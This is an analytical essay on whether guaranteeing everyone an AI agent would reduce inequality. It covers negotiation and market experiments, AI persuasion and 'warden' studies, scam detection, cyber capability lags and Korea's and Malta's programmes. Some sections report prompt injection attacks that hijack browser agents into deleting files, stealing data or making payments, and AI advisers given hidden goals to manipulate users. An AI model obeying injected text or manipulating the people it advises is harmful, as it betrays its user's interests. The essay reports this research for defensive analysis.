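Early agents sometimes accepted bad deals. In tests by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, agents running the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their users' budgets in 12% of cases and those running GPT-3.5 did so in 6%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The problem was worse when budgets were low, so it would have harmed people with little money most. Some agents with generous budgets revealed the budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price.

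Better models rarely accept deals that are expected to lose money. Liang and Xu told agents never to accept a contract with a negative expected profit. The weakest group of models still accepted such contracts in 19% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. Nearly all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older, non-reasoning models.

A guaranteed agent above this threshold would protect its holder from the worst mistakes, and a government could check for those mistakes automatically before a deal became final. But the holder might still get less than the other side. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 are both above the threshold, and the choice between them still changed the buyer's share by up to 17 points.

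There is reasonably good evidence within one family of models that the gap grows with the difference in capability. Zhu, Sun and colleagues ran a tournament between six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Weak sellers' losses followed the same order, at 14% for GPT-3.5, 8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Qwen2.5-14B. But Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were on sale at the same time, as were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, and none of these experiments shows what happens when a capable current agent faces one a year ahead of it, as might happen under a guarantee based on household hardware.

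### The skill of instructing an agent

Giving everyone the same model would not give everyone the same results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get a similar one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on how much their agents gained. Since everyone had the same goal and information, differences in results had to come from the instructions or chance.

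The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person over the same car. Participants' personal traits explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about those traits, and a numerical representation of the text explained 63%. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and warns that it could become a new source of inequality. Notes from a talk on the paper describe bad prompts as ones that set strict limits, such as a minimum and maximum price, and good prompts as ones that gave the agent a rich set of instructions.

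*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people took part, their agents completed more than 180,000 negotiations, and the strategy in the prompt was one of the main influences on the results.

This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where aggressive instructions had little effect. But Anthropic tested only the effect of asking for hard bargaining, while Imas and colleagues compared whole strategies. Also, in Project Deal, Claude interviewed people and Anthropic wrote the final instructions, so participants did not need to know how to write a good prompt. A public agent that interviewed its users might reduce the advantage of machine fluency, but none of these studies directly compared interviews with prompts that users wrote themselves.

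Without such help, guaranteeing everyone an equal agent could favour people who already know how to use one, as equal access to an AI assistant did among small businesses in Kenya.

### Having an agent and having none

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison with unassisted people. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with one form of help from the same AI model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate took the turn for the player. Players could ignore the help at any time.

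Zhu, Thain and colleagues compared the results with those of people who had played without AI in an earlier study. The unassisted groups achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to a delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made no clear difference. The delegate's improvement was significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10). The improvement for individual players was smaller and also uncertain. Some of the difference may have had other causes, since the unassisted groups came from another experiment.

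People who made their own offers also did better in games with delegates, so the delegate's users did not gain at their expense. Accepted offers in these games created 3.1 units of joint gain, compared with about 2.7 in the other games. Zhu, Thain and colleagues estimate that unassisted players gained 21.6% more, which they attribute to the delegates often proposing trades that helped both sides. People playing alone tend to offer cautious one-for-one swaps, which miss much of the possible gain.

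This is the best experimental case for giving everyone an agent, and it concerns the size of the total gains more than how they are divided. It applies to trades that people have not thought of or lack the time to arrange. A tenant disputing a $1,500 deposit has few such trades to find, because any money she recovers comes from the landlord.

People were reluctant to give up control. Asked which kind of help they would choose again, 44% picked the adviser and only 19% the delegate. They often changed or ignored the adviser's suggestions, and the accepted trades they proposed themselves created less joint gain. The time limit may have encouraged this, since players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took more than ten of those seconds to respond. Most tests of negotiating agents do not capture this behaviour because, as *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) notes,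 they represent the user only by a description written before the talks begin.

Some sellers, such as mechanics, know better than their customers what the customers need. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) finds that AI agents acting as consumers in such markets almost always kept more of the gains than people had in similar experiments. The agents flocked to the cheapest seller, which drove prices down from 5.2–5.8 units to 2.7–4.7 units in most versions of the market. Sellers' agents told to pursue their own interest still cheated almost whenever they could. The buyers gained from having other sellers to go to, so the result is weak evidence of how well an agent would negotiate with a landlord over a deposit, where the tenant can't turn to anyone else.

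### Market rules that reduce the gap

If haggling favors the better agent, a market could instead use rules that leave less room for skill. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Bidding less cannot lower the price you pay, and it may lose you the item.

Older models often got this wrong. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-4o that valued an item at $33 but bid $31 because it tried to guess its rivals' bids. If a rival had bid $32, the agent would have missed a gain of $1. Different families of models made different mistakes, so the choice of model affected the result even when the rules were the same. In an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains, all of them correctly stayed in until the price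 reached their value. Newer frontier models planned sensibly in the sealed auction too. Sealed bids may therefore put capable agents on equal terms, while a simpler format such as the ascending auction also protects people with weaker agents.

Matching systems, which assign people to places such as jobs or schools based on their stated preferences, also replace haggling. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) concludes that agent markets need such systems to prevent market failure, but finds that some models behaved less rationally than others under the same rules. The rules may have been too complicated for some models.

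When Liang and Xu repeated their negotiations with agents that could exchange only numbers, most of the differences between companies' models remained. Removing conversation raised GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer from 42% to 51% when it negotiated with a copy of itself, but shifted results for two of Google's models in favour of sellers. Banning persuasive talk would therefore help some people and hurt others, depending on which company's model they used.

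Posted prices remove haggling but make it more important to search well. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated markets in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors with listed prices. When the system gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for consumers. When agents had to search for themselves, results worsened, especially for smaller open models. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced consumers' gains, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

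Bansal and colleagues compared whole markets run on different 2025 models, rather than setting strong agents against weak ones. Their results still suggest that a good public search service could provide much of the benefit of a better agent, because weaker models performed much closer to stronger ones once someone else had found the right businesses.

Customers' agents also favored the earliest offers, which could hurt small sellers. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third, so a fast reply was 10 to 30 times as likely to be accepted as a slow one. A self-employed plumber with a slow, rationed agent could lose jobs to a firm with a faster one even if her price were lower. A rule that made agents wait and compare all offers received within, say, a minute would remove that advantage with almost no downside.

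Markets can also reduce inequality between agents. In *Diagon* (2026), agents that could pay each other to do tasks ended up with more equal wealth than agents that had to do every task themselves. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 under perfect equality and approaches 1 as inequality rises, was 0.33 with the market and 0.42 without it. However, 14% of the adequate work in the market was underpaid. The agents also traded for themselves rather than on behalf of people, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

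Someone would still have to adopt fairer rules. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the emerging technical standards for agents cover how an agent reaches a service, pays for it and proves its identity, but not yet how to decide who gets something when many agents want it.

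## Tests of defence against more capable systems

Fraudsters will not follow fairer market rules, so a person also needs her guaranteed agent to protect her from systems that try to deceive her, break into her accounts or take over the agent itself. Experiments suggest that a weaker AI is more useful against deception than in haggling. In computer security, its usefulness depends a lot on who else is defending the same software.

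### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI persuades people who have no such protection. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000.

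AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and debaters who had practised against it matched it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. An assistant could in principle check claims as fast as another AI makes them, but trials so far have mostly tested warnings.

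In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months they could no longer detect an effect on giving. The fading matters less to someone who has already sent the money or signed a settlement.

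Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access to the most persuasive systems would not remove every imbalance, because the developers could still decide which positions those systems would argue for.

### What a warning can do

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences warning that such systems can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Their attitudes moved 48% less than those of people who read no warning, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. Telling people which side the AI would argue made no clear difference.

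To reduce a chatbot's influence, the warning has to be about persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to conceal that goal. The label alone gave people no new information, since at least 98% of those without it also knew they were talking to an AI. EU law has required chatbot providers to disclose that fact since August 2026, but it does not require them to disclose persuasive intent.

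A campaign might obey a law requiring it to disclose its intent, but a fraudster would not. A personal agent could warn its user without the cooperation of either.

People can also protect themselves without an agent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. This made the odds of an AI persuading them 42% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 37%. A government could therefore start with lessons and warnings, which cost much less than giving everyone an agent.

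### A weaker assistant against a stronger persuader

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weaker assistant can protect someone from a stronger persuader. In the study, 120 people made decisions, such as choosing an investment fund or a job candidate, with advice from an AI running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In some conversations the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker fee. Half the participants also had a "warden", running on the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the conversation and privately warned them about manipulation.

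The manipulative adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The warden helped most with investments, where it cut the adviser's success rate by 45 percentage points. In hiring, the reduction was 19 points and not statistically significant.

Wachowiak and colleagues then varied the warden's quality in simulations in which language models also played the person being advised.

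| Warden | Manipulative adviser succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak, same model as the person being advised | 13.5% |
| Middle | 12.8% |
| Strong, same model as the adviser | 10.8% |

The weak warden provided almost 90% of the protection that the strong one did. In the negotiation experiments, by contrast, a weaker model could lose much of its user's share. This is probably because a negotiator has to outperform its opponent, while a warden only has to notice that something is wrong and leave the decision to its user.

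Wardens also raise false alarms. In the study with people, honest advisers succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In hiring, for example, the warden sometimes wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user.

A warden therefore prevents about 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and causes about 9 in every 100 honest ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the warden would do more harm than good when fewer than about one in five conversations were manipulative. In practice, losing one's savings to a fraudster usually does more harm than ignoring some good advice, and some of the changes the warden caused were harmless. But a warden that interrupts every conversation would still be a poor design for people who mostly get honest advice.

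The adviser in these tests also could not see the warden's private messages. An adviser that expected a warden might tell the user in advance to ignore it. The study with people used models only one generation apart, so a guaranteed agent that lagged further behind might protect its user less.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested a browser companion, based on an open-weight model, that looked for signs of manipulation such as flattery and brand bias. When it warned people at the moment of manipulation, they followed the AI's slanted recommendations 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% without the companion. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly help, and neither did making them write a response to each warning, although each group had only about 30 people. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves.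 The companion could therefore protect people who had not learned to recognise manipulation, but only while they had access to it.

### Scams aimed at people and at their agents

American consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $12 billion the year before, according to official data cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). Many scams persuade the victim to make the payment herself, so the bank sees a normal login from her usual device. A personal agent that can follow her conversation with the scammer has evidence the bank lacks. Prevention matters because victims often don't get their money back. A US Senate investigation found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed such victims only 12% of the time in 2023.

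A small model can detect a familiar type of scam well. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 10.8 billion parameters on 571 Korean phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. It correctly classified 98% of test conversations, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, which had no special training. But the test used the same kind of scam as the training, so the model might do much worse when criminals invent a new story.

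Kim and colleagues also had 98 people listen to a simulated scam call and rate their suspicion at each stage. At the last stage, the average rating was 4.43 for people without AI help, 5.63 for people who had received one warning, and 5.73 for people whose assistant kept predicting what the caller would say next. Kim and colleagues favour the continuous predictions, but at this stage the average rating with them was only 0.10 points higher than with a single warning. Participants also knew from the start that the call might be a scam, and nobody had money at stake.

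People who are guaranteed an AI scam detector may still ignore it. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), AI assistance improved people's ability to detect scams, especially fake job offers. Participants under 25 were the most easily fooled by those offers and the least receptive to the assistance.

An agent that shops alone has to recognise scams itself. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents running on six models. They identified 97% of scam websites when asked directly, but stopped and reported the site in only 75% of runs when they had a purchase or another task to complete. A one-sentence reminder from the user that some websites may be scams raised detection by 25 percentage points and reduced the completion of legitimate tasks by only 3. A public agent could include this reminder by default, so people would not need to know how to write one.

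### How far open models lag on cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It estimates that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025.

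AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks that each needed a specific security skill, and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. It matched the best models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and a model released just under seven months earlier on the longer attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on a long attack, falling below a model that was seven months older and was not the leading model even when it was released. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so they were easier targets than a well-protected company.

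AISI warns that the estimate covers only cyber capabilities and cannot be used to infer the lag in others. An open model seven months behind on network attacks could be more or less than seven months behind in negotiation or legal work. AISI adds that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

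A later test supports that caution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, performed well below the newest frontier models. According to The Decoder, it still outperformed GLM-5.2, and it helped with offensive operations without refusing.

Criminals can download the same open models as everyone else. On short tasks that both models solved every time, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the older Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A public agent built on an open model could therefore check its user's devices often at little cost, but a criminal could also afford to attack more devices.

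### When defence is easier than attack

Defence can need less capability than attack when one defender can protect everyone. If someone finds and fixes a flaw in a web browser, the update protects every user who installs it, including people who have no agent or whose agent could not have found the flaw.

Defence is harder when every weak point has to hold. Suppose a household has 20 accounts and devices, and each withstands 99% of attacks. An intruder who attacks each one once has an 18% chance of getting into at least one. To reduce that chance to 2%, each would have to withstand 99.9% of attacks.

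A modest personal agent can help with much of this work, for example by installing updates, replacing reused passwords and closing old accounts. These tasks require patience more than advanced skill. The agent is less likely to help against an intruder who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about, because there is no fix to install.

### Attacks on the agent itself

Defence also depends on the personal agent itself, which is vulnerable to the prompt injection described earlier. The model processes a web page's text together with its user's instructions, so it can mistake hostile text on the page for an instruction from the user. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that such attacks can make an agent delete files, steal data or make payments. In Anthropic's tests that year, the attacks succeeded against its browser agent 23.6% of the time before the company added protections.

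The best systems have become much better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

Much of the protection comes from software around the model. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without that software and in 0.5% with it. Anthropic's earlier tests show how the same protection affects cheaper and stronger models:

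| Model | Successful attacks, model alone | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (cheaper) | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (stronger) | 8.0% | 1.4% |

The cheaper model was easier to hijack in both cases, but with safeguards it was much safer than the stronger model alone. A government that provided a modest agent could therefore protect people better by paying for good safeguards than by buying a slightly better model without them. Someone who runs an open model on her own computer would have to find and maintain such safeguards herself.

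Low failure rates can still be dangerous when attackers try repeatedly. In an earlier Gray Swan test described by The Decoder, a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards.

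Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in good results. Other developers publish less. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI, in its report on GPT-5.5, tested only one route of attack, using attacks it already knew about. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic has described even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

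Giving everyone the same agent would increase that risk in one respect. If 100 million people used it and each person's agent encountered one hostile page a year, a 1% success rate for attacks would mean a million hijacked agents a year. An attacker who found a weakness could also exploit it in all of them. The provider could fix the weakness for everyone at once, but only after somebody noticed it.

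### Why the public gets weaker cyber functions

The strongest models could help people find and fix security flaws, but developers withhold this help from most users. In August 2026, OpenAI tested the public GPT-5.6 Sol and the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber on advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, according to CyberScoop.

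OpenAI then applied the same policy to a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra because of its hacking abilities. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber functions.

The case for this policy is that a model that can find software flaws for its user to fix can also find them for its user to exploit. If 8 billion people had the full functions and one in 100,000 misused them, there would be 80,000 attackers. Most other people would gain little, because they do not maintain software and could not fix a flaw in their phone's operating system even if an agent found it. Attackers can also exploit a flaw before users have the fix, since maintainers have to write and test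 each patch and users have to install it.

Critics of restriction can answer that it also burdens defenders. Axios reported that many defenders get high refusal rates from frontier models, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* says that OpenAI's commercial models block most cybersecurity prompts. A large bank can apply for special access, but a volunteer who maintains a tenants' union's website may not know how to apply or may not qualify. A criminal can use an open-weight model that does not refuse. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, restriction delays access to a given capability by only about that long.

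Restriction also lets a private company decide who counts as a legitimate defender. That would be a problem for someone whose opponent is the company or a government that influences it.

The arguments for restriction seem stronger for tools that can break into other people's systems than for requests that only help a person secure her own devices. Delaying access to break-in tools by a few months gives maintainers time to fix many flaws. OpenAI's comparison used hacking tasks, so it does not measure how well the public model handles simpler requests for help securing a device. A guarantee could reasonably exclude the most dangerous functions, but it should specify the defensive help that a provider may not refuse.

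### Protection through shared defenders

AI developers can also give their strongest cyber models to the people who maintain widely used software before the public or attackers get similar ones. Everyone who uses that software benefits, whether or not they have an agent.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave twelve major technology partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Within a month, the project had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* is more cautious, reporting that 6,202 of the findings were rated high or critical and 1,726 were confirmed as real.

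Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 97, or about 6%. Part of the delay is normal. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or around 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn about it. But many open-source maintainers have few staff, and a model that is better at finding flaws does not give them more time to check reports.

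Outsiders also find it hard to verify the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) criticised Anthropic for withholding details and expecting people to trust it. After five months, Anthropic claimed that maintainers had fixed 421 flaws. The security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public records did not add up to that figure, but still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

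OpenAI's Daybreak programme reaches further beyond software maintainers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue is for common work such as checking code and testing patches, while Daybreak Red includes GPT-5.6-Cyber and other specialised models. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can also build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products. A small business could then benefit through a service it already uses, without learning to run an agent.

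OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks and nonprofits. These organisations hold data and provide services that many people rely on, so protecting them may do more for an ordinary person than giving her the same model. But she has no say in which organisations OpenAI approves or what happens when the subsidy ends.

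Shared defences, such as a browser update that both a tenant and her landlord receive, narrow a gap that personal agents alone would leave open. They do little against deception aimed at one person. The updated browser will still display a fake repair invoice, and the tenant will need her own agent, or another adviser, to question it.

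## National programmes that give everyone an AI assistant

Governments have begun to supply residents with AI assistants. South Korea is preparing a free service for all 52 million residents, which would make it the first G20 country to offer one, according to *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026). Malta offers a year of ChatGPT Plus to residents who take a short course.

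### South Korea's "AI for All"

*Kakao, SKT and KT Begin Work on Free AI for the Whole Nation* (Cho, 2026) reports that South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT wants to make the country less dependent on foreign AI and give everyone an easy way to use Korean systems. The ministry argues that people who rely on the free versions of foreign services are exposed to usage limits and price rises, according to TechRadar's *'Other governments will be watching this closely'*. It also wants to create a home market for Korean AI companies.

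The ministry opened bidding in July 2026 and chose three consortia from six applicants on 28 August. The Korea Times' *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (2026) lists their members and models:

- **SK Telecom** leads a group that includes two credit card companies. It will mainly use its own A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters. People who find apps difficult will be able to call or text the number 1532.
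- **KT**, another telecoms company, will put its assistant inside services people already use, such as the web portal Daum, the fashion retailer Musinsa and the property site Zigbang.
- **Kakao** will offer its assistant through KakaoTalk, its messaging service, so users won't need a new app. Its partners include LG's AI laboratory and Shinhan Bank.

*'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) reports that at least half of the models in each service must be Korean and independently trained. Operators must also give at least 30% of their model usage to models from other Korean companies. Naver, which has its own large model, stayed out and was reportedly concerned about the tight schedule and having to use other companies' models.

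The half-domestic rule serves the industrial aim better than it serves users. It guarantees Korean developers some business, but a person in a dispute would prefer the best model available, wherever it was made. The rule would still help them if a foreign supplier raised its prices or withdrew.

The plan is to start with a chatbot and turn it into an agent. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the ministry would develop the service into a "one-agent-for-every-citizen model" from 2027. The consortia describe agents that prove the user's identity, apply for public services, make bookings and pay, all within one conversation. The programme runs to the end of 2030.

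### One chip for every 100,000 people

The government is supplying the consortia with 512 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026, about one for every 100,000 residents. If the chips were divided equally, each person would get 0.85 seconds a day on one B200. The equal share of the world's compute worked out earlier was 86 seconds a day on an H100, which has a little under half the B200's peak speed. The Korean share is therefore about a fortieth of the global one.

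Such a small slice can still support a chatbot, because most people aren't using it at any given moment. Nam made an estimate in July for 256 chips, which was then the planned allocation for one operator:

1. One B200 can write about 10,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters.
2. At 50 tokens a second for each user, one chip can serve 200 people at once, and 256 chips can serve about 51,000.
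3. If each user asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, she occupies her place for 40 seconds a day.
4. If peak demand is six times the average, the chips can support about 18.4 million daily users.

On the same assumptions, all 512 chips could support 37 million people, well above the government's estimate of 23 million Koreans who use generative AI. Nam points out that the result depends on small, efficient models and short, simple questions.

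The second assumption would not hold for agents. If a benefit application takes an agent 40 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that one job uses as many tokens as a chatbot user would in 20 days under the estimate. If every user ran one such job a day, the 512 chips would support fewer than 2 million people, even without counting the forms and letters the agent has to read.

Larger models would also reduce the number of users. A.X K2 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.3, so if speed fell in proportion, the number would drop from 37 million to fewer than 4 million. The actual drop may be much smaller, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

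The government's main answer is that its chips are only part of the supply. Operators have to estimate demand and invest to match it, and the state will help pay for chips and operations from 2027. KT also plans to use Korean-made AI chips and software that sends easy questions to smaller models. *KT's AI for All to Launch in December* (Min, 2026) reports KT's claim that the software cuts token use by 16% to 20%. A 20% saving would let the same chips serve a quarter more people, but that is far too little to offset a twentyfold increase from agents.

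The budget is also small. 24tv.ua's *South Korea Will Make AI Free for All 52 Million Citizens*, citing the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, puts state funding for 2027 at 250 billion won. That is about $3.50 per resident, compared with $240 for a year of ChatGPT Plus. If 20 million people used the service, the state would contribute about $9 per user. TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026) noted that the ministry has not disclosed the total cost.

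The consortia have promised unlimited use with no token limits, so they can't openly ration the service when it becomes busy. They could still slow it down or send more questions to cheaper models, which users might find hard to notice. In Anthropic's market experiment, people did not clearly notice when they had the weaker agent.

### A later start and a smaller first version

The ministry planned a public trial in September 2026, but KT did not begin testing with a limited group until October. SBS's *AI for All to Launch on the 15th of This Month* reported that, as of 1 December, the trial was still open only to people connected with the services. The next day, the ministry said all three services would open on 15 December. The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that the companies were still making final checks. There was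 therefore no public take-up to measure.

The first version will also do less than the consortia described in September. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which helps run the project, said in late November that the service would mainly be a chatbot in 2026. Agents for tasks such as booking trains and alerting people to benefits would follow in 2027, according to SBS's *AI for All to Add Agent Services Such as KTX Booking*. Bae told the cabinet that the finished service might not arrive until the end of 2027.

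Bae also said the service had reached 90% of the performance of foreign companies' paid versions, according to OhmyNews' *AI for All Offers 90% of Foreign Paid Performance for Free*. He did not explain what he had measured. If he meant the share of questions answered correctly, and a paid foreign assistant handles 90 out of 100 benefit questions correctly, the service would handle 81 and make 19 mistakes instead of 10. In September, SK Telecom's chief executive was more cautious, saying that Korean models still trailed foreign ones but had improved enough for people to use them without inconvenience, according to Jeong's *SKT, KT and Kakao to Release AI for All Beta in October*.

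The public has modest expectations of the project. *Used to ChatGPT and Gemini* (Yoon, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59, taken on 30 September. Only 10.4% knew what the project involved. While 37.4% expected it to be of lower quality than foreign AI, 40.2% expected about the same quality and 14.6% expected better. In the previous three months, 87.7% had used generative AI, and most of those had used ChatGPT.

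For most people in this age group, a free chatbot would replace something they already have. The quarter of South Koreans who pay for AI could save money if they found the free chatbot good enough. It would make the most difference to people who use no AI. The survey left out everyone over 59, and many of the people SK Telecom hopes to reach by phone may be in that group.

Each consortium aims for 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. SK Telecom and Kakao aim for 10 million each in 2027, while KT has prepared its systems for 20 million. Monthly user counts could overstate how much the service helps, because KT's assistant will appear inside popular websites, and a shopper who asks it one question about shoes might count as a user.

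### Who pays, and who sees the data

If state support covers only part of the cost, the companies need other income. According to TechRadar, the ministry expects them to find ways to earn revenue and has given the use of prompt data as an example. Prompts to a public-service assistant can include a person's debts, illnesses and family troubles. John Park of the AI company AGI, Inc. told TechRadar that this information should stay separate from advertising, commercial profiles and model training, and that people should not have to consent to other uses to get essential services.

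At the cabinet meeting on 1 December, President Lee Jae Myung asked why people would switch from an assistant they already found more convenient. He opposed making the service free and suggested giving people coupons, so that companies would have to compete. He also proposed a "data dividend", which would pay heavier users more. Bae had suggested rewarding people who shared records of their activity.

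Coupons would give people a stronger position than a free service from a fixed list of companies, as long as people could spend the coupons with any good provider. A user with a bad assistant could then take her coupon elsewhere. The data dividend is riskier because a person who badly needs the money has the most reason to share her records, which are also the most sensitive if she is applying for benefits or fighting a debt.

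The head of the promotion agency admitted that early planning had given little weight to privacy and side effects. In late November, less than three weeks before the launch, the agency was still discussing protective measures with the consortia.

Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI testing company RAIDS AI, asked whether the government, the company or both would be accountable when an agent caused harm. He also said many citizens would not know which provider they were using. That seems plausible for an assistant built into a shopping site, although people can choose between the three main services.

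Another danger, according to 24tv.ua, is that people may mistake an assistant's miscalculation of a benefit for an official decision. A false "you don't qualify" could do more damage than a formal refusal, because someone who believes it may never apply and so never get a decision they could appeal.

### Malta's one-year subscription

Malta bought access to an existing product. Under an agreement with OpenAI, residents aged 14 and over and Maltese citizens abroad can get a free year of ChatGPT Plus after completing an online course, according to NDTV's *Free ChatGPT Plus For Everyone?*. They can choose Microsoft 365 Personal instead. The University of Malta developed the course, which takes about two hours and covers the basics of AI, everyday use and learning.

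The scheme began in May 2026. In its first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people registered and 15,839 finished all three parts and received a subscription, according to figures the economy minister gave parliament (The Malta Independent, *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme*, 2026). Illum's *Government Refuses to Publish the Agreement with OpenAI* later reported that about 32,000 people had completed the course. That number is equal to 5.6% of Malta's 574,250 residents, which is a good response to a voluntary course but far from universal access.

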